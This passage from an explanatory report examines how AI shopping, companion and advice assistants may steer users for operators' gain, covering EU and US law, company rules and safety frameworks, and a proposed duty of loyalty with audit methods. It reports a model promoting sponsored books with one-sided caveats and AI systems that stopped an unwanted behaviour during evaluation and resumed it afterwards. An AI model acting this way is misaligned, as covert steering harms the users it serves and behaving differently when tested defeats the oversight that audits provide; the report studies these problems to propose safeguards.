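Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, makes a similar but broader complaint in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She welcomes the new bans but argues that the package leaves too much to users. The experiments on paid advisers support her, since telling people about a sponsor did little to change what they chose. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of consumers' time.

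The Commission has proposed stricter rules for children. Its KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would require AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, reports that the duty would extend to general chatbots and asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Providers could follow users for months, as researchers do with new medicines, but some of the children would have become emotionally dependent by then.

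### American rules

The main federal rule, the Federal Trade Commission Act, long predates chatbots. It prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. The shopping assistant could break this rule by calling its three kettles the best value available. Listing the kettles without that claim would be harder to challenge, because shops have no general duty to mention their cheapest product.

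Several states, including California, New York and Connecticut, have passed laws specifically on companion chatbots (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). California's SB 243 requires a companion to disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and requires its operator to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. It also lets injured users sue without waiting for a regulator. The disclosure and suicide rules would not stop a companion from telling a lonely adult that a subscription would bring them closer.

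So far, companies have faced more pressure from lawsuits and complaints than from the new statutes. Mills reports that, within 14 months, companion platforms settled five cases over users' deaths and faced a complaint to the FTC. Italy also fined the companion app Replika €5 million under European data protection law, partly over weak age checks. None of these actions required a court to decide when affection becomes manipulation.

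### What AI companies say about steering

The companies' own rules go further than the law in some respects. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. They counted selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts as steering, so the health adviser's method would break the rule. But the words "of its own" do not rule out steering users in pursuit of the operator's agenda, and most paid steering starts with the operator.

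Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals with operators more directly. They may restrict and adjust what Claude does but may not turn it against the users it is talking to, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. The constitution also gives Claude a rule of thumb close to the hidden-influence test: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 promoted sponsored books when instructed to in the bookshop study. Praising a decent novel may not be against a reader's interests, but adding caveats only to unsponsored ones is hard to reconcile with that rule of thumb.

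Google's guidance for its Gemini app has focused more narrowly on balanced answers about divisive public issues. A research paper by Gabriel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, goes further. It suggests training assistants to tell users explicitly when and how the assistant is trying to influence them. It also suggests less authoritative language and an easy way to check a claim against other sources. These recommendations don't bind Google's products.

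The companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. They have treated persuasion very differently:

- **Google DeepMind** added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings.
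- **OpenAI** had tracked persuasion as a separate risk but dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through its Model Spec and its rules for users.
- **Anthropic** said in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it recognised the risk of highly persuasive models but did not understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it.

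Even Google's threshold is far too high to cover advice about buying a kettle. These frameworks are meant to prevent disasters, so a model could pass every test in them and still cost each of its users £15 a year.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and many financial advisers have a duty of loyalty, which means they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. They may not take secret payments from the other side, and they must avoid conflicts of interest or get the client's informed consent to them. A client can establish a breach of this duty by showing that the adviser took a hidden commission, without proving that the adviser lied or exploited a weakness.

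Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, want to build AI agents on this principle. They call the project Loyal Agents. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes a customer whose dishwasher has broken. The agent makes a shortlist from Consumer Reports' test results, orders the machine the customer picks, and reports a musty smell in the new machine to the manufacturer. When the smell persists, the agent checks the returns policy, sends the dishwasher back and helps the customer choose a replacement.

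The project divides this story into five tasks, starting with the easiest. Researching a purchase doesn't require an account or another party. Sending feedback is slightly harder, and looking up an account requires secure access to personal data. Buying something puts money at risk. Returning it is the hardest, because the agent must work with the shop and the delivery company, then check that the refund arrives.

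The plan includes tests to confirm that the system performs as expected, and development will concentrate on cases where everything goes right. This is a sensible way to build software, but it mostly shows whether an agent can complete a task, and a disloyal agent can also order a dishwasher and have it delivered on Saturday.

A legal duty of loyalty would have to fall on the operator, since nobody can sue a model. It would require at least four things of the operator:

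- It takes no payment that depends on what the user chooses, unless the user has knowingly agreed.
- It tells the user about facts that would matter to them, including a cheaper product that is just as good.
- It uses what it learns about the user only for that user's benefit.
- It follows the user's own goals, and doesn't replace them with its own idea of what is good for them.

The shopping assistant would break the second rule, and also the first if the shop's higher profit counted as payment. The companion would break the third, because it uses what it has learned about someone's loneliness to sell them something. The health adviser would break the second and the fourth. Only the coach would follow all four rules. The duty would also avoid the main weakness of Article 5, because an adviser can be disloyal without causing significant harm.

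An auditor with access to the system could look for a breach by swapping the commissions in the suitcase example. The auditor would ask for a suitcase 1,000 times while suitcase A pays the higher commission, then 1,000 times after the swap. A loyal adviser would recommend A equally often in both rounds, apart from chance variation. If the system recommends A 55% of the time when A pays more and 50% when A pays less, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40.

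The auditor could also plant products where the right choice is known, like the two funds in the Bayreuth experiment. To look for omissions, the auditor could compare what the agent found with what it showed the user, which requires records of its searches as well as its replies. Reading the system prompt would catch the crudest instructions.

Outsiders can do little of this without the operator's cooperation, so a duty of loyalty would need a regulator with the power to demand that cooperation. Tests can also miss problems that appear only with certain users, such as the vulnerable ones in Williams and Carroll's simulations. Gabriel and colleagues mention AI systems that stopped an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resumed it afterwards. Auditors would therefore need to pose as a wide range of customers, including lonely and indebted ones, and also check records of real conversations.

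Even when the operator is honest and the agent is loyal to its user, the agent can have an accidental bias, such as favouring the first hotel in a list. It can also be bad at its job, like the weaker agents that got worse prices in Anthropic's experimental market. The Consumer Reports project has put off negotiation, where that weakness would cost users most. On a shared kitchen speaker, it isn't clear which family member the agent should be loyal to.

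A loyal agent also needs shops to let it in, and Amazon has already shut out Meta's Muse.
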